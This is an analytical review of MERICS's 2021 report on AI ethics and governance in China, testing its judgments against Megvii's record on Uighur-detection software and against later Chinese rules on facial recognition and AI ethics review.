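# MERICS's 2021 Report on AI Ethics and Governance in China, and How Its Judgments Have Held Up

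## What the 2021 report claimed and what it rested on

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 20-page report on AI ethics and governance in China, on 24 June 2021. Its author, Rebecca Arcesati, was an analyst at MERICS. By then Chinese ministries, research institutes and technology companies had issued many sets of AI ethics principles. These were published statements of values for AI, such as fairness or human control, with no legal force of their own. Arcesati asked who had written them, what the writers stood to gain, and whether anything had changed in practice. The PDF edition has the same text but is titled *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*.

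MERICS was founded in November 2013. The Mercator Foundation was its only funder until 2018, after which, according to MERICS, it sought further money from public and private institutions. By its tenth anniversary it had more than 40 employees and a second office, in Brussels, according to MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023). Three months before the report appeared, China's Foreign Ministry imposed sanctions on ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021) described this as retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese officials whom the EU accused of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uighurs live. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations against it. The dispute is relevant here because some of the report's firmest evidence concerns Xinjiang.

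### The plan and the principles

Arcesati's account begins in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The cabinet wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a timetable for governance, with a first set of laws, ethical norms and security assessments due by 2025 and a comprehensive system by 2030. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts et al., 2021) highlights another of the plan's aims, which was for China to become the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. Ethics therefore entered Chinese AI policy partly as an area in which China wanted to compete with other countries.

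Three sets of principles followed in 2019. On 28 May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), released the Beijing AI Principles, a set of 15 covering research, use and governance. Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Nesta, a British innovation foundation whose work Arcesati draws on, found their content close to existing international principles, but distinctive in its detailed goals for practice and its philosophy of "optimising symbiosis" between people and machines.

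An industry alliance drafted the second set, the Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the alliance, which had more than 250 regular members. New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* noted that it was unclear whether all of them would sign a final version. In June, a MOST expert committee issued eight Governance Principles, which Arcesati treats as the most official statement of China's position. The principles are harmony between people and machines, fairness, widely shared benefits, respect for privacy, safety and control, shared responsibility, cooperation across borders, and rules that can adapt quickly as the technology changes.

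Companies also had codes. Under Tencent's 2018 code, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, and Arcesati considers it the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced. Baidu had put forward four principles. None of this was binding. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed a law that would sort AI systems by risk and set requirements for the riskier ones. Arcesati's European readers already had that draft when they asked what China was doing.

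### Five judgments

Arcesati opens with four key findings. Together with what she writes about companies further on, they come down to five judgments:

1. Many actors, not only the top leadership, shape China's rules for AI.
2. A wide gap separates principles from practice.
3. The rules restrain companies but leave the state's security uses of AI nearly free.
4. Companies can hardly refuse the state, and they profit from supplying it.
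5. China's part in international AI governance will grow, and Europe should engage with caution.

The evidence for judgment 1 is mostly a record of who took part in AI ethics and governance work. MOST's expert committee brought together academics and executives, including one executive each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Universities and companies worked on the Beijing AI Principles. Local governments also took part. MOST had announced 15 AI pilot zones by March 2021, and some had ethics plans, such as a governance working group in Shanghai and a planned committee in Jinan.

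Arcesati cites episodes of public anger. In 2018, social media users angrily criticized Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, for saying that Chinese people would readily trade privacy for convenience. A man sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over facial recognition and won. In August 2019, the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over data and copyright. Regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, and soon afterwards the authorities required online services to label video and audio made with deep learning.

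This evidence shows that many people took part, but Arcesati is cautious about how much they influenced the outcome. She writes that Beijing oversees the debate and keeps it "within the strict limits of the party-state's goals and interests", where the party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken as one system of rule. She also leaves open how far scholars can move policy. ZAO is probably her best example of influence, because a rule came so soon after the outcry, but even there she writes only that the rule was "apparently" a reaction.

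Judgment 2 starts from companies' reasons for publishing principles. The leadership wanted them to regulate themselves, and a 2020 white paper from MIIT's think tank named companies as the main governors of AI for the near term. A company that spotted harm early could also hope to avoid trouble with regulators and customers, and presenting its ethics work at conferences helped its image. Real safeguards, however, took money and time, and Arcesati found that few companies had followed their principles with procedures. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey, had similarly reported that Tencent did not appear to have an internal board to review its AI. Megvii had an ethics committee, but Arcesati could not establish that it had changed anything.

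### Healthcare and self-driving cars

She then looked at whether practice in particular sectors had gone further than the general statements, and found that it had in healthcare. Authorities from the State Council down to the medical products regulator had issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. They usually treated medical AI as medical equipment and put it through the existing risk assessments, with an emphasis on safety and data security. There was reason to worry about data security, because by one Chinese count healthcare accounted for 60 percent of the data breaches that organisations reported in 2017 and 2018.

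An equipment check of this kind can pass a system that works well on average but badly for one group of patients. Arcesati says the approach left such bias unaddressed. The healthcare system's ethics committees can examine individual uses of AI and might have caught it. But technology firms, not healthcare companies, developed most of the sector's AI, and the committees had no authority over those firms. In several provinces and cities, the committees also had no one who understood AI. For this part, Arcesati relies on a single Chinese article by Wang Yue and Dai Haiyang from August 2020.

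A small number of fatal accidents in China and abroad had made the safety of self-driving cars a higher priority. The state's industrial planners lowered their market-share targets for autonomous vehicles in February 2020. China had had regional standards for road tests since 2017, and regulators aimed for a basic system of standards by 2025. Baidu was one of 11 international companies behind a white paper on safety frameworks, its security laboratory led the work on China's first technical specification for connected vehicles, and its researchers studied attacks that trick a car's vision system.

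In both sectors, the rules had advanced furthest where an ethical problem was also a problem of product safety or data security. Manufacturers, ministries and passengers all want cars that do not crash. No similar coalition is pushing to prevent bias against a group of patients, and a powerful coalition supports the surveillance of a minority.

### Why Beijing sees no contradiction

Arcesati thinks the Chinese leadership could be sincere about the principles despite what police were doing with AI in Xinjiang, though a European reader might see hypocrisy. The Party ranks security and stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy, transparency and individual rights. These goods include political security, the Party's term for protecting its own rule. The Party-state also claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective, which lets it decide what counts as harm. Once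 it has classed part of the Uighur population as a terrorist threat, surveillance of Uighurs in its view protects everyone else. An official can pursue that surveillance while sincerely wanting medical AI to be safe and shopping apps to respect privacy.

Judgment 3 rests largely on the example of data protection law. New rules limited what companies could collect but left the government, in Arcesati's words, "nearly unrestrained power" to use citizens' data for policing. The draft Personal Information Protection Law covered state bodies, but she expected little from that because officials could always invoke national security or the public interest. Several video surveillance projects across China had required the ability to detect Uighurs.

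If political security comes first in the Party's own ethics, then the missing ethics committee for medical AI is a failure to carry out the principles as the Party understands them, but surveillance in Xinjiang is not. Arcesati does not quite make this distinction explicit. It matters because more laws and procedures could narrow the gap in Judgment 2, which is about principles that nobody has put into practice, but might not change the practices in Judgment 3, which the principles were never meant to cover.

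Judgment 4 rests on the fact that the government both supports AI companies through policy and buys their products. A company that pledges fairness may therefore also be bidding for police work. Hikvision and Dahua, two makers of surveillance cameras, won bids worth more than $1 billion from public security bureaus in Xinjiang between 2016 and 2018. Arcesati also names Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk in connection with software for tracking minorities, and Alibaba for facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs. Companies' profits from this work are well documented, but the claim that they could hardly refuse it is an inference from the political system. The inference is plausible, though Arcesati describes no company that tried to turn down such work and no penalty for doing so.

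GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) had already compared the new talk of AI ethics in China with the use of facial recognition on Uighurs and found a mismatch. Arcesati added an account of the incentives behind that mismatch, company by company and sector by sector.

### The advice to Europe

She based her forecast that China's international role would grow on a few facts. China had endorsed the G20's non-binding AI principles in 2019. Chinese experts were helping to draft UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, and Chinese companies took part in ethics projects at the main international standards bodies. China had not joined the Global Partnership on AI or signed up to the OECD's principles, both of which stress democratic values.

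From this she concluded that the EU had to engage with China. She saw shared interests in the safety of self-driving cars and in AI's effect on sustainability, and she asked Europeans to listen to the concerns of Chinese lawmakers, academics and citizens. But she urged great caution about official talk of ethics, because she thought political interests outweigh ethical ones in dealings with the government. She recommended that the EU write firm ethical standards for joint research, use its newly reformed export controls to restrict technology that could serve abuses, develop standards with other democracies, and hold Beijing to the G20 principles it had accepted.

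Her emphasis has since shifted. In *A pragmatic approach to EU-China cooperation on frontier AI governance*, Arcesati (2025) still rules out major agreements between governments, but she asks European politicians to openly support expert exchanges on the gravest risks of advanced AI. She complains that dealings with China on AI are often "viewed as taboo".

### How firm the evidence is

The 69 endnotes mainly cite Chinese policy documents, translations by Western think tanks, and the press. On surveillance, Arcesati relies on investigations by Human Rights Watch, *The New York Times* and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. She cites no interviews of her own and thanks only MERICS colleagues in her acknowledgements. Her evidence about companies is therefore limited to what they chose to publish and what investigators exposed, and she has almost none about how product teams decide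 whether to ship something. She acknowledges this gap when she calls it unclear whether corporate principles were changing research and development. The dates in her endnotes show that she gathered most of the material between September 2020 and January 2021, before the sanctions, so they do not explain her lack of access.

Some claims go further than their sources. She writes that many companies do not seem troubled by police uses of AI, but her note cites only one, the camera maker Uniview. She describes a review of Chinese academic journals but does not give the number of articles, the search terms or the selection criteria. She also makes a small dating error, placing the first meeting of an international AI standards committee in Beijing in 2019 while citing an article from June 2018. These problems do not overturn any of the judgments, but claims about attitudes deserve less trust than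 those about documents and contracts.

A larger weakness is that Arcesati compares China with other countries without measuring the difference. She writes that the gap between principles and practice is "not unique to China" but is especially pronounced there. Other work supports the first claim. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* found in 2019 that Chinese principles lacked legal enforcement, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere, and the later review *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) found that such statements in general lack specific mechanisms to make anyone respect them. For the second claim, Arcesati gives only a reason to expect a wider gap in China, which is that the Party needs AI for its vision of government. That reason is relevant to policing, but it does little to show that a Chinese hospital or car maker is further from its principles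 than an American one.

### What later scholars made of it

The fullest check on any part of the report is Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), which repeatedly cites Arcesati on the range of people in the debate and the growing influence of scholars in it. Zhu, at the University of Turku in Finland, examined in detail the academic writing that Arcesati had only sketched. He searched the main Chinese journal database for "AI ethics", kept 262 articles published in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020, and coded each for the problems it raised and the remedies it proposed.

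Privacy came up most often, in 99 articles, followed by equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. The debate was therefore real and varied, as Arcesati had reported. Scholars called for legislation more often than for further ethical principles, by 69 to 52, which suggests that many shared her doubts about voluntary pledges. Fewer than half of the articles mentioned a real case, and those that did mostly chose foreign ones. Google appeared 41 times and Facebook 32, against 8 for ByteDance and 5 for Baidu. The articles said very little about state systems such as facial recognition for surveillance, and Zhu could not tell whether scholars avoided the subject or journals kept it out. The effect on judgment 1 is much the same either way, since scholars who rarely discuss the state's own uses of AI can do little to restrain them. Zhu also leaves open whether the binding laws that followed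 were a response to the scholars' calls or merely coincided with them.

Other work points to a smaller group of influential people. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, analysed articles on the social media platform WeChat and found that researchers had written 47.1 percent of them and members of the general public 6.3 percent. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes a fairly stable group from government, academia and business, which government actors cultivate and lead. Arcesati's choice of which part of the state to focus on also matters. She wrote mostly about MOST, whose approach the Carnegie Endowment (2022) ranked as the lightest of three because it left companies and researchers to supervise themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the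 Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made the strongest moves. The CAC published draft rules for recommendation algorithms two months after Arcesati's report, in which she mentions the agency only in the endnotes.

On judgment 5, readers have disagreed about what to conclude from how similar Chinese and European principles sound. MacroPolo (2021), a US think tank on China's economy, found the same similarity in a Chinese white paper on trustworthy AI and took it as a sign that outsiders could still shift China's approach. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, were warier of the apparent worldwide consensus on AI ethics, since moral doctrines that aspire to be universal are not universal in practice. Arcesati thought the similarity could open the way to cooperation, but added in an endnote that similar terms need not have the same meaning.

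## Megvii: an ethics committee and police customers

Arcesati's most detailed company example is Megvii, a facial recognition company that three Tsinghua University graduates founded in Beijing in 2011. By 2019 it had more than 2,000 employees, and investors valued it at about $4 billion. Its customers included phone makers, banks and city governments. Few Chinese companies had taken as many formal steps on AI ethics, but Megvii also had ties to the police in Xinjiang. It is therefore a good test of judgment 3, that the rules barely restrict the state's security uses of AI, and judgment 4, that companies can hardly refuse to supply the state and that they profit from doing so.

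### Two records

Arcesati listed Megvii's ethics work and its "human rights entanglements" side by side. The table below follows her example, except that it lists the Huawei test and the patent application under the dates when the companies did the work, well before anyone outside the companies knew of it.

| Date | Ethics work | Police work, and reactions to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Megvii becomes a technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang |
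| January 2018 | | Huawei tests Megvii's software, including a "Uyghur alert" |
| April 2019 | | The press links Megvii to software that recognises Uighurs |
| May 2019 | | Researchers report Megvii code in a Xinjiang police app, a finding they later correct |
| June 2019 | | Megvii applies for a patent on a system that can class faces as Uighur |
| July 2019 | Megvii publishes AI principles, sets up an ethics committee, and issues a code of conduct for staff and a protocol for customers | Megvii argues that it cannot prevent third parties from misusing its technology |
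| October 2019 | | The US Commerce Department puts Megvii on its Entity List |
| January 2020 | Megvii opens an AI Governance Research Institute | |
| July 2020 | Megvii's chief executive gives a speech on privacy and ethical use at the World AI Conference | |

The laboratory is the oldest and vaguest item. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding reported that Megvii had drawn attention at an anti-terrorism equipment fair in Urumqi, the regional capital, in August 2017, and had "apparently" become an official support unit of the laboratory. Ding does not say what this support involved. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State*, the regional police helped set up the laboratory to test video analysis for maintaining stability.

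The six principles that Megvii (2019) published on 8 July cover integrity, human oversight, technical robustness, fairness, accountability and privacy. None of them mentions police customers. Under integrity, the company wrote that "we do not weaponize our technologies". The principles are loosely worded, though. On privacy, Megvii promised to protect the personal information of "end users", and the end user of a police camera system is presumably the police force, not the person walking past the camera. On fairness, it promised to minimise bias and to make its products available to people of any race. Megvii could arguably keep both fairness promises while selling a product that sorted faces by ethnic group, if the product sorted them accurately.

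All of the work in the table that Megvii itself did on recognising Uighurs came before its principles, so it does not show the company breaking a promise it had already made. But Megvii applied for the patent just a month before it promised fairness. It published the principles after damaging reports in April and May, and about seven weeks before it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. This timing fits Arcesati's point about companies' concern for their image, though it cannot prove Megvii's motive.

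### The "Uyghur alert"

IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) provides the best evidence of what Megvii's software could do. Through a Google search, IPVM's researchers found a confidential test report, dated 8 January 2018, on the website of Huawei, China's biggest technology company. Huawei had supplied the cameras, servers, storage and network for the test, and Megvii the face recognition software. The testers checked dozens of the software's "basic functions" and recorded passes for the "Uyghur alert" and for determining a person's ethnicity from the face. IPVM's president, John Honovich, later explained that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police could review it and respond.

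Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company replied that it had only run a test, which "has not seen real-world application", and that it supplied general-purpose products. A week later it added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried CNBC's account, neither company denied that the document was genuine. China's Foreign Ministry called the story slander.

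Huawei's first reply is compatible with the document, because a test report cannot show that any police force used the alert. Megvii's is harder to accept. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) explained that developers have to build ethnicity detection separately from face recognition, using thousands of Uighur faces that people have picked out by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours. Healy works for IPVM, so he is not an independent check on its findings, but he also cites Megvii's patent application of June 2019. In it, the company described sorting people into "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown" and connecting the system to facial recognition that the police had already built.

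IPVM and Healy establish that Megvii had worked on ethnicity recognition and that Huawei had recorded it as working, but they do not show police using it. A patent application does not prove a sale, and Honovich doubted that software could recognise ethnicity accurately even in perfect conditions.

Another well-known allegation against Megvii turned out to be largely wrong. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* described an app that police in Xinjiang used to collect data on residents and investigate people whom a central system had flagged as suspicious. The researchers examined the app's code and found Face++, Megvii's face recognition platform, in it. They first wrote that the app used Face++ to match faces with identity photos. Megvii checked its access logs and told them that nobody had ever actively used the account in the code. Human Rights Watch then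 confirmed that the Face++ code did not work, published a correction and removed Face++ from its recommendations. Arcesati included the correction in her timeline. A case against Megvii has to rest on the Huawei test and the patent application rather than the app.

### What the police asked for

Healy's evidence about buyers explains Megvii's incentives better than any document about Megvii itself. In 2017, IPVM found a draft Ministry of Public Security standard for face recognition in surveillance systems, which included the attribute "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published that draft, but a similar national standard from the same year "recommended" that systems detect ethnicity and skin colour, without naming any group, and later standards repeated this. A supplier of the standards told IPVM that companies should treat "recommended" as mandatory.

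Local police then put the demand into their tenders. A project in Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, required systems that could tell Uighur from Han faces, and buyers in Jiangsu and Gansu provinces asked for much the same. A company that refused to offer the function could be excluded from the bidding and lose the contract to a competitor, without anyone having to threaten it. Arcesati only sketched this mechanism for judgment 4.

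However, IPVM (2019) noted that the tenders did not reveal who was supplying the software. The demand for it is well documented, and so is Megvii's ability to meet that demand, but no contract shows that Megvii was the supplier.

Megvii's main defence was that it did little business in Xinjiang. When the US Commerce Department added it and 27 other Chinese companies and agencies to the Entity List in October 2019, the company said there were "no grounds" for the decision. *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019) reported the company's figures, which put revenue from Xinjiang projects at about 1 percent of its total in 2018 and at zero in the first half of 2019. If correct, these figures are evidence that Megvii did not depend on Xinjiang. They do not show how much it earned from the police overall, because Yulin and the other places in Healy's examples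 are outside the region.

The company also pointed to its terms of sale, telling the South China Morning Post (*Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*) that clients had to agree not to use its technology for illegal purposes, "including the infringement of human rights". Taken literally, that clause should have ruled out much police work in Xinjiang, since Human Rights Watch found that many surveillance practices there appeared to break Chinese law. But in the same year Megvii argued that it could not prevent misuse by third parties. A seller that cannot see how police use its software has no practical way to enforce such a clause.

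### A committee with no known decisions

Megvii set up an ethics committee voluntarily, before Chinese rules required many organisations to have one. According to Arcesati, its members were executives and outside experts. The South China Morning Post reported from the company's Hong Kong prospectus that the committee would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations, and that employees could raise concerns with it in confidence. By 2021, Megvii's *招股说明书（上会稿）*, the prospectus for a planned listing in Shanghai, defined it as a committee of the board. On paper, then, the committee had access to the people who could stop a sale.

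Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of its ethics committee, but Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had never joined. He said Megvii approached him in mid-2019 and he declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". Megvii filed the prospectus in late August, so it may have listed him while waiting for his answer. If his account is right, though, the company described its committee to investors before the members had met.

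There is no public record of the committee blocking a sale, changing a product or looking into the "Uyghur alert". Companies rarely publish such decisions, so it may have acted anyway, but Megvii had strong reasons to publish one. From October 2019 it was trying to persuade the US government that it did not belong on the Entity List, and having refused even one police contract on ethical grounds would have been its best argument. When IPVM asked about the Huawei test in December 2020, Megvii gave a general denial that did not mention any review.

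### Sanctions, failed listings and a change of business

Megvii did face consequences for its links to Xinjiang, but they came from abroad. The Entity List cut it off from American technology unless the US government made an exception, and the Huawei test had run on chips from the American company Nvidia. The sanctions also complicated its plans to sell shares. In November 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019), the Hong Kong exchange asked about complaints that Megvii had not adequately disclosed the risks of US sanctions. The application lapsed in February 2020.

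The sanctions may not be why the listing failed. AAStocks' *《新股消息》上市申請失效 曠視科技:仍在按部就班推進*, a Hong Kong news item, cited reports that Megvii had passed its hearing at the exchange and had postponed the share sale because of the pandemic. Megvii said at the time that it was preparing to apply again.

Megvii turned instead to Shanghai, where it hoped to raise at least 6 billion yuan (about $925 million), according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba-Backed Chinese AI Startup Megvii Files for Shanghai IPO*. The Shanghai prospectus showed that revenue growth had slowed from 47 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2020, when revenue was 1.39 billion yuan. Excluding one-off items, the company lost 1.55 billion yuan in 2020, more than its revenue. Sanctions and the pandemic both fell within that period, and the accounts do not separate their effects.

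According to the AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), Megvii won approval for the listing in September 2021 but withdrew its application in November 2024 amid high staff turnover. Yin Qi, the co-founder who had run the company, stepped down that month. He became chairman of what is now Qianli Technology, which develops driving systems with the carmaker Geely. In January 2026 he also became chairman of StepFun, a large language model developer that had just raised more than 5 billion yuan. Caixin says he aims to bring such models into phones and cars.

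China's three main AI authorities all supported Megvii while the US was sanctioning it, and its ethics record did not seem to affect that support. In 2019, the year of the sanctions, the CAC gave its software platform an award. MIIT selected the company for a programme of priority AI projects, and MOST approved it to build a national platform for image recognition. Megvii listed the award and the two projects in its Shanghai prospectus as proof of official recognition.

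That supports the part of judgment 4 about rewards. The part about refusal remains unproven, because there is no sign that Megvii ever turned down police work. Yin's later career suggests a limit to the claim, since he left the surveillance market for another one and kept official and commercial backing. His reasons appear to have been commercial, as investors had moved on from face recognition to language models. But the pressure that Arcesati described may apply mainly to companies whose product the police want to buy.

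### The wildlife park and the rules of 2025

Megvii's customers also faced growing public unease about face scans. In a 2019 survey that Arcesati cites, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. That year, a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over face scans at the entrance, in the first civil lawsuit about the technology. The visitor's victory set off an intense debate online, and other high-profile cases followed. Lawmakers tightened the limits on collecting biometric data, and several cities introduced or considered restrictions.

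National rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated them. The rules would have settled the wildlife park case in the visitor's favour, because an organisation may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method can serve the same purpose. It must also offer a convenient alternative to anyone who declines.

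An organisation that scans faces must also have a specific purpose and a real need to do so. It must explain what it is doing and, if it relies on consent, ask for that consent separately and let people withdraw it. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must agree. The data must normally stay on the scanning device and not be sent over the internet. The organisation must assess the risks to the people it scans before it starts, and keep the assessment for at least three years. Once it holds face data on 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to register with the provincial branch of the CAC or a higher office. No one may install facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets.

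These are real constraints on companies, and they fit the first half of judgment 3. But CSET's translators point out a large gap, which is that the rules do not apply to research and development or to the training of algorithms. A company could train an ethnicity detector on thousands of labelled faces without following any of the rules.

### Do the rules bind the police?

The law's text contains no exemption for the police. It applies to any "organization or individual" that decides why and how to process personal information, which could include a police force. This is a change from 2019, when Human Rights Watch found that China's privacy rules covered only the commercial sphere. Judged by the text alone, Arcesati's phrase "nearly unrestrained power" would need some qualification.

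In practice the police keep most of their freedom. The duty to inform people, the limits on storing and transmitting data and the right to an alternative do not apply where other laws or national regulations provide otherwise. In public places, organisations may install face recognition only where it is necessary for public security, a condition that seriously limits shopping centres but hardly limits the police. The CAC also encourages organisations to verify identities through state databases, so that they collect less face data themselves. That may well protect people from careless companies, but the system still relies on the state's own collection of face data.

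Enforcement is weaker still. The police are among the authorities that supervise compliance, so a citizen who objects to a police camera has no independent regulator to turn to. The police ministry had itself asked manufacturers for ethnicity detection in its standards. Chinese law already required officers to show a warrant before searching someone in a criminal investigation, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that officials in Xinjiang showed one before searching people's phones.

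The rules may not cover ethnicity detection. The CAC defines facial recognition as technology that uses facial information "to distinguish an individual's identity". A system that labels a passer-by as Uighur without identifying the person arguably falls outside that definition, and the rules do not mention ethnicity. The camera maker Dahua had built such a function into software for city police and advertised it in 2019 as "real-time Uyghur warnings". Healy's examples date from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot show whether police have ordered less ethnicity detection since the rules took effect. But little in the rules would stop a buyer who still wanted it.

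Rules on facial recognition apply even less to censorship. In 2018, the MIIT think tank that later organised the industry's self-discipline pledge recommended using AI to automate censorship and monitor public opinion. Companies also built tools for this work. iFlytek, a speech technology company, has helped police monitor communications in minority languages, and rules about faces do not cover voices. Alibaba's cloud division offered a content moderation service called Cloud Shield, which could detect Uighur faces in online pictures and videos, without needing to identify the individuals, and flag the material for review or removal.

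## Ethics review: from voluntary principles to a legal duty

Megvii had set up its ethics committee voluntarily. In July 2021, weeks after Arcesati's report, MOST released draft opinions on ethics in science and technology, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as part of an effort to create review boards within companies and research institutions. On 25 September, MOST's expert committee published another set of ethical norms, with six basic and 18 specific requirements. Some were demanding, such as a right for people to stop dealing with an AI system or shut it down at any time. But the committee did not specify how anyone would enforce the norms and mentioned no punishments, as the translators point out in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

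By spring 2026 the authorities had made ethics review compulsory for much AI research. In a review, a committee or an outside service centre approves, amends or rejects a project. The change bears most directly on judgment 2, because Arcesati's main complaint about companies was that they had principles but no procedures. How the rules were made also tests judgment 1, that many actors shape such rules.

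### Who wrote the rules

MOST had released the draft opinions, but the final version, which required ethics reviews, came from higher authorities. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it in March 2022. According to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), the opinions required universities, hospitals, laboratories and companies doing sensitive work in fields such as AI to set up ethics committees. They also required a list of high-risk research and, between 2021 and 2025, legislative research on AI ethics.

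MOST and nine other bodies followed in September 2023 with ethics review measures that covered all of science, from animal experiments to AI, and took effect on 1 December. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission was to advise, but the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, had approved the measures, according to MOST's notice (2023).

MIIT then took the lead on AI. It published a draft for comment in August 2025 and issued the final trial measures with nine other bodies the next spring. News reports date the measures to 2 or 3 April 2026, but the Chinese text, reprinted in a newsletter by the Institute of Physics, CAS, gives 20 March as the date they were issued and took effect. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) dates their publication to 2 April, so they were in force for almost two weeks before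 publication.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists MOST, the CAC, the health commission, the central bank and the national association of scientists among the ten bodies in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). The police ministry is not among them, nor is the military science committee that co-signed the 2023 measures. MIIT's leading role matters because its job is also to make the industry grow. It gave a whole chapter of the regulations to standards, training, technical tools and help for small companies.

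The changes between the draft and the final text suggest the consultation was more than a formality. In the draft, as translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" had to set up a committee. MIIT dropped that condition, made privacy a separate point of review, and barred service centres from doing both the first and the second review of the same project.

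One change went the other way. The draft had asked applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as those of intended use, but the final text asks only about the expected use. A developer that, like Megvii, says it cannot prevent misuse by its customers can now leave misuse out of its application. Neither version identifies who asked for these changes. Judgment 1 therefore holds up well for the details of the rules, which several ministries negotiated and outsiders could comment on, but less well for the decision to make rules at all.

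### A diagnostic system under review

In 2021, hospital ethics committees had no authority over technology firms developing, for example, software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The 2023 rules for reviewing medical research, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (National Health Commission, 2023), did not clearly close this gap, because they named hospitals, universities and research institutes but not companies. The general measures of 2023 did name companies.

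The new rules refer back to the 2023 measures, under which the firm must have its own committee if it works in a field such as AI and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Neither text defines these areas, but software that could miss a tumour would presumably fall within them. A commentary in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) goes further than the official text, stating that every organisation developing AI must have a committee.

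The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the firm, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Together, they must have expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A firm that has no committee, or whose committee cannot do the review, must send the project to a service centre.

The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithm, data sources, tests and intended patients, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. At least five committee members then meet to consider the application under six headings, which are applied to the example in the right-hand column of the table.

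| Criterion | What the committee examines | A question about the scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Does it find tumours that doctors would miss? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data, and steps against bias and discrimination | Does it work as well for women as for men? |
| Control and reliability | Performance in unusual conditions, and the user's power to intervene | Can a doctor overrule it? |
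| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks, and efforts to make results explainable | Can a doctor see what triggered a warning? |
| Traceable responsibility | Records of data, models and systems, and staff qualifications | Can the firm reconstruct why it missed a tumour? |
| Privacy | Protection of data from collection to use | Who can see the patients' scans? |

Arcesati found the question about fairness missing in 2021. Biased software could now fail its review, at least if the committee asks for results by group.

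The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. Approval needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The firm can appeal within three working days, but only to the committee that made the decision. After approval, the committee must normally check the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Low-risk projects and small changes can go through a simplified procedure with two reviewers.

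Some projects also need an expert re-examination, a second review that the authorities organise. MIIT and MOST list three kinds:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

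The scan software is probably on the list if it sends patients home without a doctor looking at their scans, but probably not if it only marks suspicious areas for a doctor to examine. If it is on the list, the provincial authorities would convene a panel of at least five leading specialists, with experts in ethics and law, and exclude anyone from the firm's own committee. The panel has another 30 days to decide whether the first review was lawful and reasonable. If it approves, the firm's committee must check the project every six months.

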